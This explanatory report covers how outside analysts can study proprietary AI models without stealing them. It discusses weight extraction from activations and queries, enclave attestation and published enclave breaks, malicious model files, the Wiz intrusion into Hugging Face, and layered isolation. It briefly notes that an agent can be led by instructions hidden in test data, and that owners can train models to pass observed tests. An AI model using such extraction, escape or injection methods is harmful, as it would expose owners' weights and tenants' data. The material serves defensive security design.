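Much of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of input numbers, x, by a grid of weights, W, to get a list of outputs, y. The formula is y = Wx. Take a tiny layer in which W has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 0). The first output is twice the first input plus three times the second, and the second output equals the first input. An analyst does not know W but can see the numbers that enter and leave the layer:

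- The input (1, 1) gives the output (5, 1).
- The input (1, −1) gives the output (−1, 1).

Adding the two lines shows that (2, 0) would give (4, 2), so (1, 0) gives (2, 1), the first column of W. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that (0, 2) would give (6, 0), so (0, 1) gives (3, 0), the second column. The analyst now has all four weights without opening the model file.

The same method works at any size. A layer with 8,192 inputs needs 8,192 input-output pairs in which no input is a linear combination of the others. Each token of text can supply one pair, so about 6,000 words might be enough. If the layer also has 8,192 outputs and each number takes two bytes, the recordings come to about 268 megabytes, twice the size of the weights they reveal. They would fit within a daily egress cap of one gigabyte. Rebuilding a 140-gigabyte model this way would still take months under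 that cap, because the thief needs at least as many recorded numbers as there are weights.

Real models are harder to reconstruct than this example suggests. The method needs exact numbers from both sides of the same multiplication, and a recording from one point in the model supplies only one side. Rounding introduces errors, which grow when the inputs resemble one another. A network also applies nonlinear functions between multiplications, so adding and subtracting pairs no longer isolates a column. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that recovering a deep network exactly from its numerical outputs is not an ordinary linear regression problem. But it finds that several stages of existing extraction methods need information, such as gradients and hidden activations, that black-box access does not provide and a grey-box interface might.

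Some of the weights may also never affect the model's output on ordinary text. In a toy model from *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), 87.5 per cent of one layer's parameters could take other values without changing any output. This gives an owner limited protection, because a thief doesn't need those values to copy the model's behaviour on the same kind of input.

Attackers can already recover a language model's last layer without access to its internals. This layer uses matrix multiplication to turn a short list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered it from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in ordinary queries. The recovered layer was exact except for differences, such as a rotation, that leave the outputs unchanged. Khilar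 argues that the attack stops there because the outputs do not contain enough information to determine the layers below.

Someone who can query a block in the middle of a network may be able to build a working substitute for it. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) fed chosen numbers into one block of a small image classifier and measured how its outputs curved around a point. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the block's first set of weights, most of them closely. They used 12,000 more queries to build a replacement block, and the classifier containing it agreed with the original on more than 92 per cent of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise hindered the attack until they changed the spacing of their queries.

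These blocks took only 64 inputs. The number of queries grows as 2d² + 1, where d is the number of inputs, so a block with 8,192 inputs would need about 134 million. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover another component, the attention layer, but only in a simplified setting.

An analysis interface might let an analyst set the activations entering an internal block and read those leaving it, which an ordinary chat interface does not allow. Owners should be wary of offering both abilities together, even though steering experiments need something close to that. It is safer to run the analysis on the owner's servers and send back finished results. Casper and colleagues note that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. A small subset of weights may be harmless to share, while the products of weights and activations may allow someone to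 reconstruct the weights. They suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have someone rule on the dispute.

### Trusting what the owner shows

When the model stays on the owner's machines, the analyst sees whatever the owner loads. An owner that has paid for a diagnosis has little reason to cheat, but it can still load last month's version by mistake. If the report will go to a regulator or an investor, the owner also has a motive to show its best-behaved model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Later changes to filters or instructions can also make the findings outdated.

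An analyst on site can hash the file under study and compare the result with the hash of the deployed model, if the owner allows access to both. A remote analyst cannot rely on this check, because the owner's server could return any hash. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests statistical signatures, which test whether the audited and deployed models are the same. It also recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Uploading the weights solves only part of the problem, because the host knows which file it analysed but still has to trust the owner that customers use the same one.

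The owner also controls the timetable. *Expanding External Access* reports that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An analyst that holds its own copy for a month can repeat a test that gave a surprising result without asking anyone.

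### What the arrangement costs both sides

Installing an analysis company's software on the model owner's machines exposes the company's methods, which are its main asset. The owner, or an intruder in the owner's network, can copy the program and study it. An owner who watches the tests can also train the model to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for evaluation environments that keep the owner from observing or influencing the tests, which is difficult when the owner runs the hardware. Double-blind evaluation, which hides each side's material from the other, needs special protection built into the hardware.

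Support is expensive too. An analysis company that hosts the weights can tune its software for one set of machines. If the software runs at fifty customers' sites instead, the company may have to support fifty combinations of processors, storage systems and security rules. When a run fails at a customer's site, the error log may contain confidential data, so the engineers cannot simply ask for a copy. Some customers will also delay updates and keep running versions with known flaws. A permanent remote-support connection would make repairs easier, but it would give anyone who broke into the analysis company a route to every customer's weights. The owner should open a connection only for a particular repair, watch what the engineer does, and close it afterwards.

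Much of the remaining work falls on the owner. RUSI's list assigns every technical control to the developer. *Expanding External Access* warns that even frontier companies may lack staff with the time and experience to implement such safeguards, and suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. A twenty-person start-up may have nobody to appoint. It probably also rents its processors, in which case its weights are already on a cloud provider's machines.

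## The case for a host that cannot read the weights

A small model owner with nobody free to supervise outside analysts may have to upload its model, and the weights are then readable in the host's memory whenever a job runs. An enclave is designed to prevent the host from reading them. It is a protected area of a computer, now often a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the machine's operator cannot obtain.

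If enclaves work as intended, an intruder who takes over the host's systems finds only encrypted data, and the host's engineers cannot copy the model. The host can also keep its own software hidden from the customer, which it could not do if the software were installed at the customer's site.

### How the weights reach the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for running a model in an enclave. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. On an analysis platform, the procedure would go like this:

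1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the host's ordinary storage. The decryption key stays in a key service.
2. The host starts an enclave. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the analysis program, the system records its hash.
3. The processor signs these hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is the attestation. The graphics processor (GPU) produces one of its own.
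4. The enclave sends the attestations to the key service, along with a new public key that it has just generated. The service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with the owner's list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it over.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs the approved analysis and releases only the results that the owner's rules allow. When the enclave stops, the processor destroys the memory key, and whatever was in memory becomes unreadable.

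An attacker might try to reuse an old attestation from a machine whose software has since changed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual defence, in which the verifier first sends a random number that the enclave must include in the signed report. The report also contains the enclave's new public key, so an attacker who forwards a genuine report from one machine cannot collect the decryption key on another.

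The GPU needs its own protection because it is a separate device and does most of the calculation. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode that encrypts data traveling between the processor and the GPU and turns off debugging features that could expose the GPU's memory. An operator can also attach a GPU without this mode to a processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that data then travels between them unencrypted and that the arrangement is not fully secure.

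Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out machines with enclaves, so an analysis company does not have to own one. If it rents one, the enclave has to keep out both the analysis company and the cloud provider.

### What the owner still has to trust

The owner no longer has to trust the host's administrators with the weights but still depends on the chip maker, the key service, the code in the enclave and the rules about what may leave it.

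If the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, an attacker can sign false attestations. The chip's lowest-level software is also closed, so outsiders cannot compare it with its source code. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same version, so an operator cannot prepare a special one for a single victim. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves without any help from the manufacturer, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees.

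The code is a bigger problem for an analysis platform than for most users of enclaves. An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, and even a program that sends the weights to a competitor has a valid hash. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner supplies the software that handles the weights, and the operator only runs the machines. On an analysis platform, the host writes the analysis program, so the party the enclave is meant to keep out also supplies the code that processes the decrypted model.

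Someone the owner trusts therefore has to read that code and confirm that it produces the program with the attested hash. The surest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed programs, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source, though it accepts that high-security projects may need a source review or an outside audit. An owner whose main worry is the host should treat its project as high-security.

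The review must also cover everything else in the enclave, including the operating system and the machine-learning libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component the job doesn't need, because a flaw in any component could expose the weights.

The key service needs as much protection as the enclave, because anyone who can edit its policy can approve their own program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, changes the policy and decrypts the model without touching the enclave. A key service run by the cloud provider also gives that provider a way to get the weights. The owner can avoid this by running its own key service, away from the host, if it has the skill to build one that checks attestations correctly. The owner should also remove old versions of the analysis program from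 the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, and the service would send it the key.

The rules about output matter more with an enclave than with an ordinary upload, because the host's analysts work outside the protected area. After an ordinary upload, they work inside it, and the egress limit sits between them and the internet. With an enclave, every chart, log line and error message they see has already left the protected area. If the interface shows them raw activations in bulk, they may be able to use those activations to reconstruct weights. In practice, the enclave gives analysts much the same grey-box access as a server run by the owner, except that the server is in somebody else's building.

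A cap on egress also protects less than it seems to. The encrypted model sits in the host's ordinary storage, where the host can copy it freely, so a malicious program in the enclave could expose all 140 gigabytes by leaking only the 32-byte decryption key. The owner should therefore require a small, separate loading program to receive the key, decrypt the weights and erase the key before the analysis program starts.

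### The double-blind pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has twice helped evaluators and AI companies test a model in an enclave. The aim was a double-blind evaluation, which keeps the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the company.

The first pilot took place in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and data. After both organisations approved the program, the enclave fetched the real files and ran the program on them, and the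 researcher received the result.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the other 96 per cent of the time preparing and approving the computation. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company with a secret model would want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the first pilot did not reach the central goal, because neither side had anything confidential at stake.

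The second pilot did involve real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google has not released. AVERI, an American auditing institute, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

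Both sides had code to hide as well as data. Google did not want to reveal how its model runs, and evaluators often want to hide their methods. But neither could safely approve a program it wasn't allowed to read. Even a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. Software checks this before the other side approves the program.

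Google could not fully meet this condition. Replacing all of its proprietary components with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect some of the code or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system builds because each one uses a private signing key.

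The technical report contains few measurements. The test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the stated overhead of less than 5 per cent comes from NVIDIA's earlier tests of the chip. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test and then gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score.

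In the second pilot, Google owned both the model and the machines, so its weights never entered another company's data centre. If the memory encryption had failed, Google's administrators could have read AVERI's prompts, but no outside administrator could have read Google's weights. The pilot shows that an outsider can run a private test beside a commercial model on terms that both sides accept. It is much weaker evidence that an enclave protects weights from an outside host's administrators.

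The 2024 pilot ran on machines owned by a third party, Microsoft, but its model was public. MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for testing medical AI, is a closer precedent for a small model owner. Trask and colleagues mention that it has evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's cloud enclaves. The maker of a heart-ultrasound model would be in much the same position as the owners of those models.

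Both pilots were also limited to prompts and answers, which is usually defined as black-box testing and is far simpler than recording activations or editing a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name interpretability research as a possible use of enclaves but leave it outside their design. Larger models add another difficulty because they need many GPUs at once. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, but OpenMined warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model.

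### Certifying software that the owner may not read

An analysis company may refuse to show customers any of its code. A customer can then see from the attestation that a program with a certain hash is running, but has to take the company's word for what that program does. Imamura (2026) proposed a way around this in *Attestable Audit*. Imamura works at Acompany, a Japanese firm with a confidential-computing laboratory.

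The proposal uses two enclaves whose own software is public, so that anybody can check what they do:

- The company puts its secret source code into a building enclave, which compiles it. The enclave signs a statement that source code with hash A produced a program with hash B.
- The company puts the same source into an auditing enclave, which runs automatic checks on it. This enclave signs a statement that source code with hash A gave certain results.

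When the company later runs the program for a customer, the attestation contains hash B. The customer uses the first statement to trace B to A, and the second to trace A to the audit results. The customer then knows how the running program performed in the audit without seeing its code.

The same method could certify a model. An auditing enclave would run a benchmark on the weights and sign the score together with the hash of the weight file. A public server program could attest to the hash of the weights it has loaded for customers. An analyst working remotely on the owner's machines could then confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested, without trusting a hash from the owner's server.

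So far this is mostly a design. Imamura's prototype ran a simple security scanner over Python scripts inside an Intel enclave, and did not test any weights. Imamura also points out that a company could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so customers should specify in advance which audits they want. The value of a certificate also depends on the type of audit. A mathematical proof can establish a property of a program, while a test with random inputs can show only that nothing went wrong during that test. A simple scanner would probably catch a careless network connection, but would be much less likely to catch a program that hides weights in the last digits of a legitimate result.

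### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers published several attacks in 2025 and 2026 that undermine the hardware itself. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that two of the 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, defeated Intel and AMD enclaves using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The security site OffSeq says the equipment for Battering RAM costs about $50. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory.

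In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. They needed physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. An earlier estimate for such a set-up was around $170,000. The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns remain visible. They obtained the key that its attestations depend on from a fully updated Intel machine.

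An attacker could do more damage with that key than by reading one machine's memory. The researchers could use it to sign false attestations on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running unprotected GPU jobs. During weight release, an attacker with such a key could set up a fake enclave, and the key service would send it the decryption key. The attacker would not need to tamper with the host's servers, since one genuine machine bought second-hand might be enough.

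The chip makers replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks, as SecurityWeek reported in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

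This reply is reasonable for a company that rents from a large cloud provider, whose data centres have guards and whose staff have little interest in one customer's model. It does not help an owner whose host keeps the servers in its own building, where the people who could attach a device to the memory are the people the enclave should keep out. RAND's guidance for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, requires enclaves with protection against physical attack. Intel and AMD do not promise that protection for their processors, so it has to come from the building's physical security.

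An owner can therefore ask the analysis company to rent its enclaves from a cloud provider that is independent of both. The key service should then release keys only to machines in that provider's data centres. Chuang and colleagues describe location checks for this purpose. They also describe a stricter version in which the service keeps a list of individual processors and refuses all others, so a key stolen from a machine not on the list is useless.

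Other attacks need no physical access. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, which attacks AMD's enclaves from the host's software. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud operator could use it to read and change protected memory and to forge attestations. It succeeded every time and required no code inside the victim's enclave. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*, a post by pipogipo, summarises Staleus, another 2026 attack on the same AMD technology. Guarding the building does not stop software attacks. The key service can refuse machines with outdated firmware, but that helps only after the manufacturer releases a fix.

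Side channels are a subtler weakness. A program in an enclave shares parts of the processor with the host, and the host can learn something by watching which areas of memory the program uses, even though it cannot read their contents. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built a tool, TDXRay, that does this on three generations of Intel server processors, and used it to recover users' prompts to a language model. The prompts leaked while the processor was splitting them into tokens, before the GPU received anything, so the GPU's protection did not cover them.

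TDXRay threatens the owner's test data more directly than its weights. If a hospital sends patients' notes to an enclave as test prompts, a dishonest host might read them. Intel also excludes this kind of side channel from its promises. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a replacement for the vulnerable step. The replacement's memory use looks the same whatever the text, and they found the slowdown acceptable. An owner can make that replacement a condition of approval.

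A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. GPUs can also leak data when several tenants share one. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrates a hidden channel between separate partitions of an NVIDIA GPU, through which cooperating programs could pass 8,500 bits a second. At that speed a 140-gigabyte model would take more than four years to leak, while a 256-bit decryption key would take about three hundredths of a second. The researchers could also tell which of ten kinds of job another tenant was running, with 94 per cent accuracy. An owner can prevent both leaks by requiring a whole GPU for its job.

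These attacks show that an enclave cannot substitute for a trustworthy host, but it still makes theft harder. An intruder with administrator rights can read unprotected weights straight from memory, whereas reading them from an enclave takes an unpatched flaw in the processor or a person with tools beside the server. Most of the professional criminals whom SL2 and SL3 are meant to stop would probably look for an easier victim. A leading state would not, so an owner who fears an attack by one should keep the weights on its own servers.

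### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a machine down. They ran the same jobs on the same server, which had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the confidential mode on and then off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if the slowdown is small.

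| Job | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU with standard software | 35–39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations run at almost full speed, and the delay comes from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 without it. Well-configured software avoids most of this delay by sending all the commands for one step together. In a test with about 181 commands per step, the bundled version ran 4 per cent slower in confidential mode. When the processor sent the commands one at a time, each step took 2.4 times as long.

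Analysis is likely to fall nearer the slow end. To read or change activations between layers, a researcher has to interrupt the model, which tends to break up the bundles. Large batches of text reduce the effect because each command then does more work. Moving the results off the GPU should not be a serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second over the encrypted link to a single GPU. At that rate, Goodfire's 33 terabytes of recordings would take 55 minutes to move.

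However, the confidential mode disables detailed timing and profiling of GPU programs, since these could reveal protected data. An analysis company would have to tune its software outside the enclave, using a public model, and hope that the secret model behaves the same way.

Two cryptographic methods would reduce the reliance on chip makers, but both require far more computation than an enclave. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer, so a host could run a model without decrypting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet fast enough for AI models of useful size. The activations would also be encrypted, so the analyst could not study them without the owner's key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true, for example that a hidden model reached a certain score, without revealing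 the data. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for heavy work such as auditing code with an AI model, because their overhead grows with the complexity of the computation, whereas an enclave slows any computation by a roughly constant factor. Whoever produces the proof also needs the weights, so the method does not hide the model from a host that runs it. It suits an owner who keeps the model and wants to prove something about it to outsiders.

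### Research when every program needs approval

People's time is a more serious constraint than computing. Trask and colleagues concluded in both 2024 and 2026 that legal agreements and code review delay a double-blind evaluation more than the hardware does. This is tolerable for a benchmark, because the evaluator writes one program and runs it once. But research on a model's internals involves trial and error. If each change took the 27 minutes that people spent on the 2024 pilot, a researcher who changed the program twenty times a day would need nine hours of approvals.

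Analysts can remove many of the errors beforehand by practising on a mock model. To handle the remaining errors, the owner can approve a fixed set of tools once, as with an ordinary upload, and let the analyst vary the details. The list of permitted functions from the 2026 pilot could extend this arrangement to programs the owner has never read.

However, that list only stops a program from opening its own network connection. It does not control what the program puts in its approved result. A benchmark score is only a few numbers, which leaves little room to hide anything. A probe that reads 8,192 activations is also small, at about 16 kilobytes with two bytes per number. A sparse autoencoder for the same layer with 65,536 features takes up about 2.1 gigabytes, enough to hold 1.5 per cent of a 140-gigabyte model. Somebody who wanted the whole model could request one autoencoder after another.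 The owner should set a size limit for each type of result, counted over the whole project, and keep autoencoders inside the enclave.

AI agents that plan and run experiments, such as the one in Goodfire's Silico, need the same treatment. An agent has to read results to choose its next experiment, so if its language model runs on another company's servers, everything it reads leaves the enclave. The host could run the agent's model inside the enclave, which would require more GPUs and more code to review, or restrict the agent to results that a human analyst would also be allowed to see.

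An edited model is easier to return from an enclave than from an ordinary host. The approved program can encrypt the new weights for the owner before they leave protected memory, so the host cannot read them.

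## Can a shared service contain hostile files and code?

A shared platform has to protect each customer's weights from other customers, as well as from outsiders and its own staff. Unlike most online services, an analysis platform cannot refuse to run what customers send, because its work consists of opening model files and running experiments that strangers supply. Anyone who pays for an account can therefore put code on its machines.

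A tenant may upload a hostile file without knowing it. Many companies build on a model downloaded from a public hub, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) describes several ways malicious code can get into the download. An attacker can republish an altered copy of a popular model, take over a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with a stored copy along the way. A hospital could then upload an infected heart-scan model in good faith.

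AI agents that run experiments introduce code that no person has read. NVIDIA advises treating all such code as untrusted, because the instructions behind it may come from an untrusted source. On an analysis platform, that source could be a sentence hidden in a tenant's test data.

### How opening a file can run code

Pickle stores a Python object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, Python follows these instructions. Some supply data, and others call functions from libraries on the machine. An ordinary model file calls the function that assembles a block of weights, but a malicious file can call one that runs system commands. These commands run during loading, before any analysis begins, with the same permissions as the program that loaded the file.

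Safetensors removes this danger because loading a file in this format only copies numbers into memory. PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to build models, has also made pickle safer. Its default "weights-only" loader calls only functions on a fixed list, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. But some harmless models need functions that are not on the list. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a test in which the loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. Some popular publishers therefore require users to turn the protection off, which an analysis host should never do on a shared machine.

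Even a file without instructions can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Unit 42 notes that researchers at JFrog, another security company, found such bugs in applications that use the newer formats. Many libraries also rely on separate tools, such as Meta's Hydra, to save and restore a model's settings. If a settings file can specify which Python function to call, loading it carries some of the same risk as loading a pickle file.

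Some models also come with their own code. If a developer invents a new kind of layer, the weights are useless without code that implements it. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in around 45,000 repositories across five model hubs. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run this code only when the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in the library that let an attacker run code through a model's configuration. Immersive Labs' *Unauthenticated RCE in EXO* reports a similar problem in EXO, a program for running models on a cluster of computers. EXO would download any model a user named and run the code that came with it.

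A host can convert every pickle file to safetensors on arrival, but the converter has to open the pickle first. The conversion should run on a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords, or other tenants' files. The host then keeps only the safetensors file and destroys the machine. For common architectures, the host can use its own copy of the model code, so it only needs to run a tenant's code for unusual models.

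### How well scanners find malicious files

Pradhan and colleagues tested five open-source defences on 3,000 malicious model files and 3,000 popular models that they assumed were harmless. They built the malicious files themselves, using three new attack methods.

| Defence | How it works | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 0 | 0 |
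| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Looks for functions missing from a list of safe ones | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Refuses functions missing from a list of safe ones | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

These attacks were new, so the scores understate how well the scanners detect familiar malware. PickleScan flagged all five examples of an older trick. But an attacker who wants a valuable model can test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. Hugging Face's own five scanners did little better on sample files. One flagged two of the three kinds of attack, and none flagged the third.

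The weights-only loader did better than its score suggests. It stopped 2,000 malicious files and missed 961, but all 961 used the same method, which works only if the victim has already installed a software package from the attacker. That method fails against a host that uses its own fixed set of libraries and never installs packages at a tenant's request.

Lists of dangerous functions fail because Python offers many ways to do the same thing. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with test files that perform forbidden actions through functions missing from the lists. ModelTracer, which scans files by running them, recognised one, but only after the malicious call had run. Such a scanner therefore needs its own isolated machine, and a file may behave differently if its code detects that it is running in one.

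False alarms are a further problem because malicious files are rare. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier search of about 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, or roughly one in 8,400. At that rate, 10,000 files uploaded to a platform would include about one malicious file. If the platform wrongly flagged harmless files as often as the weights-only loader did, it would also get 180 false alarms. Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and catches known attacks, but the host has to assume that some hostile files will get through.

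### What Wiz reached inside Hugging Face

In April 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz published research that tested a malicious model file on Hugging Face, which runs customers' models on its own machines as well as distributing them. The researchers altered GPT-2's pickle file so that loading it would give them control of the program that loaded it. They then uploaded it as a private model and asked the platform to run it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files for malicious code, but it would run even those it had flagged because so many of its users still relied on the format.

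The researchers' code ran in a container, which packages a program with its libraries and separates them from other programs on the same machine. The container could contact the cloud's credential service, which gives each machine the keys it needs to use other parts of the cloud, even though a customer's model has no reason to use this service. With the machine's keys, the researchers could list the other jobs in the cluster and obtain secrets that might have given them access to other customers' models.

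Wiz's researchers found another way in through Spaces, which hosts customers' AI applications. Running applications were well confined, but the platform built them from customers' instructions in a different environment. From that environment, the researchers could reach an internal store of packaged applications that also served other customers. According to Wiz, they could have overwritten every package in the store, planting malicious code in other customers' applications.

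Wiz recommended blocking containers from the credential service and requiring a login even for internal stores. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues and had better isolated the areas where models run. It kept accepting pickle files, with scans and warnings, but said it might drop the format later. After these repairs, the platform suffered another intrusion in July 2026. An analysis host has far fewer customers than Hugging Face and can refuse to load pickle files outside its converter.

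### Flaws in the walls themselves

The steps Wiz described relied on services the container could reach and did not require a flaw in the container software, but such flaws also exist. A container needs extra software to use a GPU, and part of that software runs with full control of the machine. NVIDIA fixed serious flaws in its version, the Container Toolkit, in September 2024 (CVE-2024-0132) and July 2025 (CVE-2025-23266). Either flaw could let a hostile container take over the machine and every other tenant's job on it. A host can install the fixes quickly, but it should expect more flaws of this kind.

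Some products try to confine code without a container by removing dangerous commands from the programming language. Cyera's *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* reports a single architectural flaw that exposed seven products. It contrasts restrictions inside a language with isolation by the operating system, which limits the files a program can read and the connections it can make, whatever language it uses. Removing commands from Python has the same weakness as a scanner's list of dangerous functions, because somebody will find one that was missed.

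### Two designs for users' analysis code

Researchers who study a model's internals want to write their own experiments, so a platform has to decide how much freedom to give them. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon gave them almost complete freedom. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that a researcher starts a server that holds a model, then attaches small Python functions to named points in the model. When the model runs, each function can record or replace the activations at its point. The server accepts any Python code and also lets researchers read the model's weights.

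The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for academic researchers, took a more restrictive approach. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how a researcher's program became an "intervention graph", a list of mathematical operations and the places in the model where they apply. In one example, a graph switches on three neurons and the model answers "lie" instead of "truth". The server inserted these operations into the model's calculation for that request only and left the original model unchanged. Many researchers could therefore share one loaded copy of a model instead of spending time and money loading their own.

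Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that Garçon could not do this safely, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. According to Anthropic, however, several users may share a server, which stores each connection's recordings separately. Separate storage keeps colleagues from mixing up their results, but it would not stop a hostile user whose code runs in the same program. Anthropic could accept that risk because all the users were its own researchers, who could download the weights anyway.

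NDIF no longer works as the 2024 paper describes, although its project page still says that the service executes intervention graphs. The current documentation for NNsight, the software researchers use to write NDIF experiments, says "Your code runs directly". The code runs in a thread beside the model and pauses whenever it needs a value that the model has not yet computed. Since version 0.5.16, NNsight (2026) has sent the researcher's source code to NDIF's servers, partly so that the researcher and the server can use different versions of Python. Ordinary Python conditions and loops now work, which makes the software easier to use. But the graph format no longer limits what a request can contain, so a company that copies the current software can get protection only from restrictions on the server.

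*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that runs analysis tools alongside a live model and limits how users can define them. The paper surveyed 20 published methods and found that each could be described by four properties: whether it reads or changes a value, under what condition, at which point in a layer, and in which layers. A user specifies these properties and picks from 15 ready-made GPU programs. The system rejects requests that don't fit the model and gives each tool separate working memory. Blum and colleagues built it for speed, not as a defence against attackers, and developers can add their own GPU programs. A host using it for security would have to forbid those additions or review each one. The host would also need another system for work outside a live model, such as training a sparse autoencoder.

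Proprietary models lose the main advantage of sharing. NDIF saves money because many researchers study the same public model, but a company's secret model has only one owner, so two tenants have no reason to share a loaded copy. NDIF's protections also suit public weights better than secret ones. Its users work on a copy of the model's parameters, which protects the original from damage but does not keep the parameters secret. An analysis host can load each tenant's model separately and let the tenant run any Python code beside it, as long as that copy stays isolated.

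### Isolation in layers

No single isolation method is reliable enough to contain hostile files and code, so a host should combine several. The table lists the usual ones, roughly from the smallest unit to the largest.

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | One job reading another's memory by ordinary means | Almost free, but both jobs can often read the same files |
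| Container | Access to other jobs' files and programs | Cheap, but all containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel |
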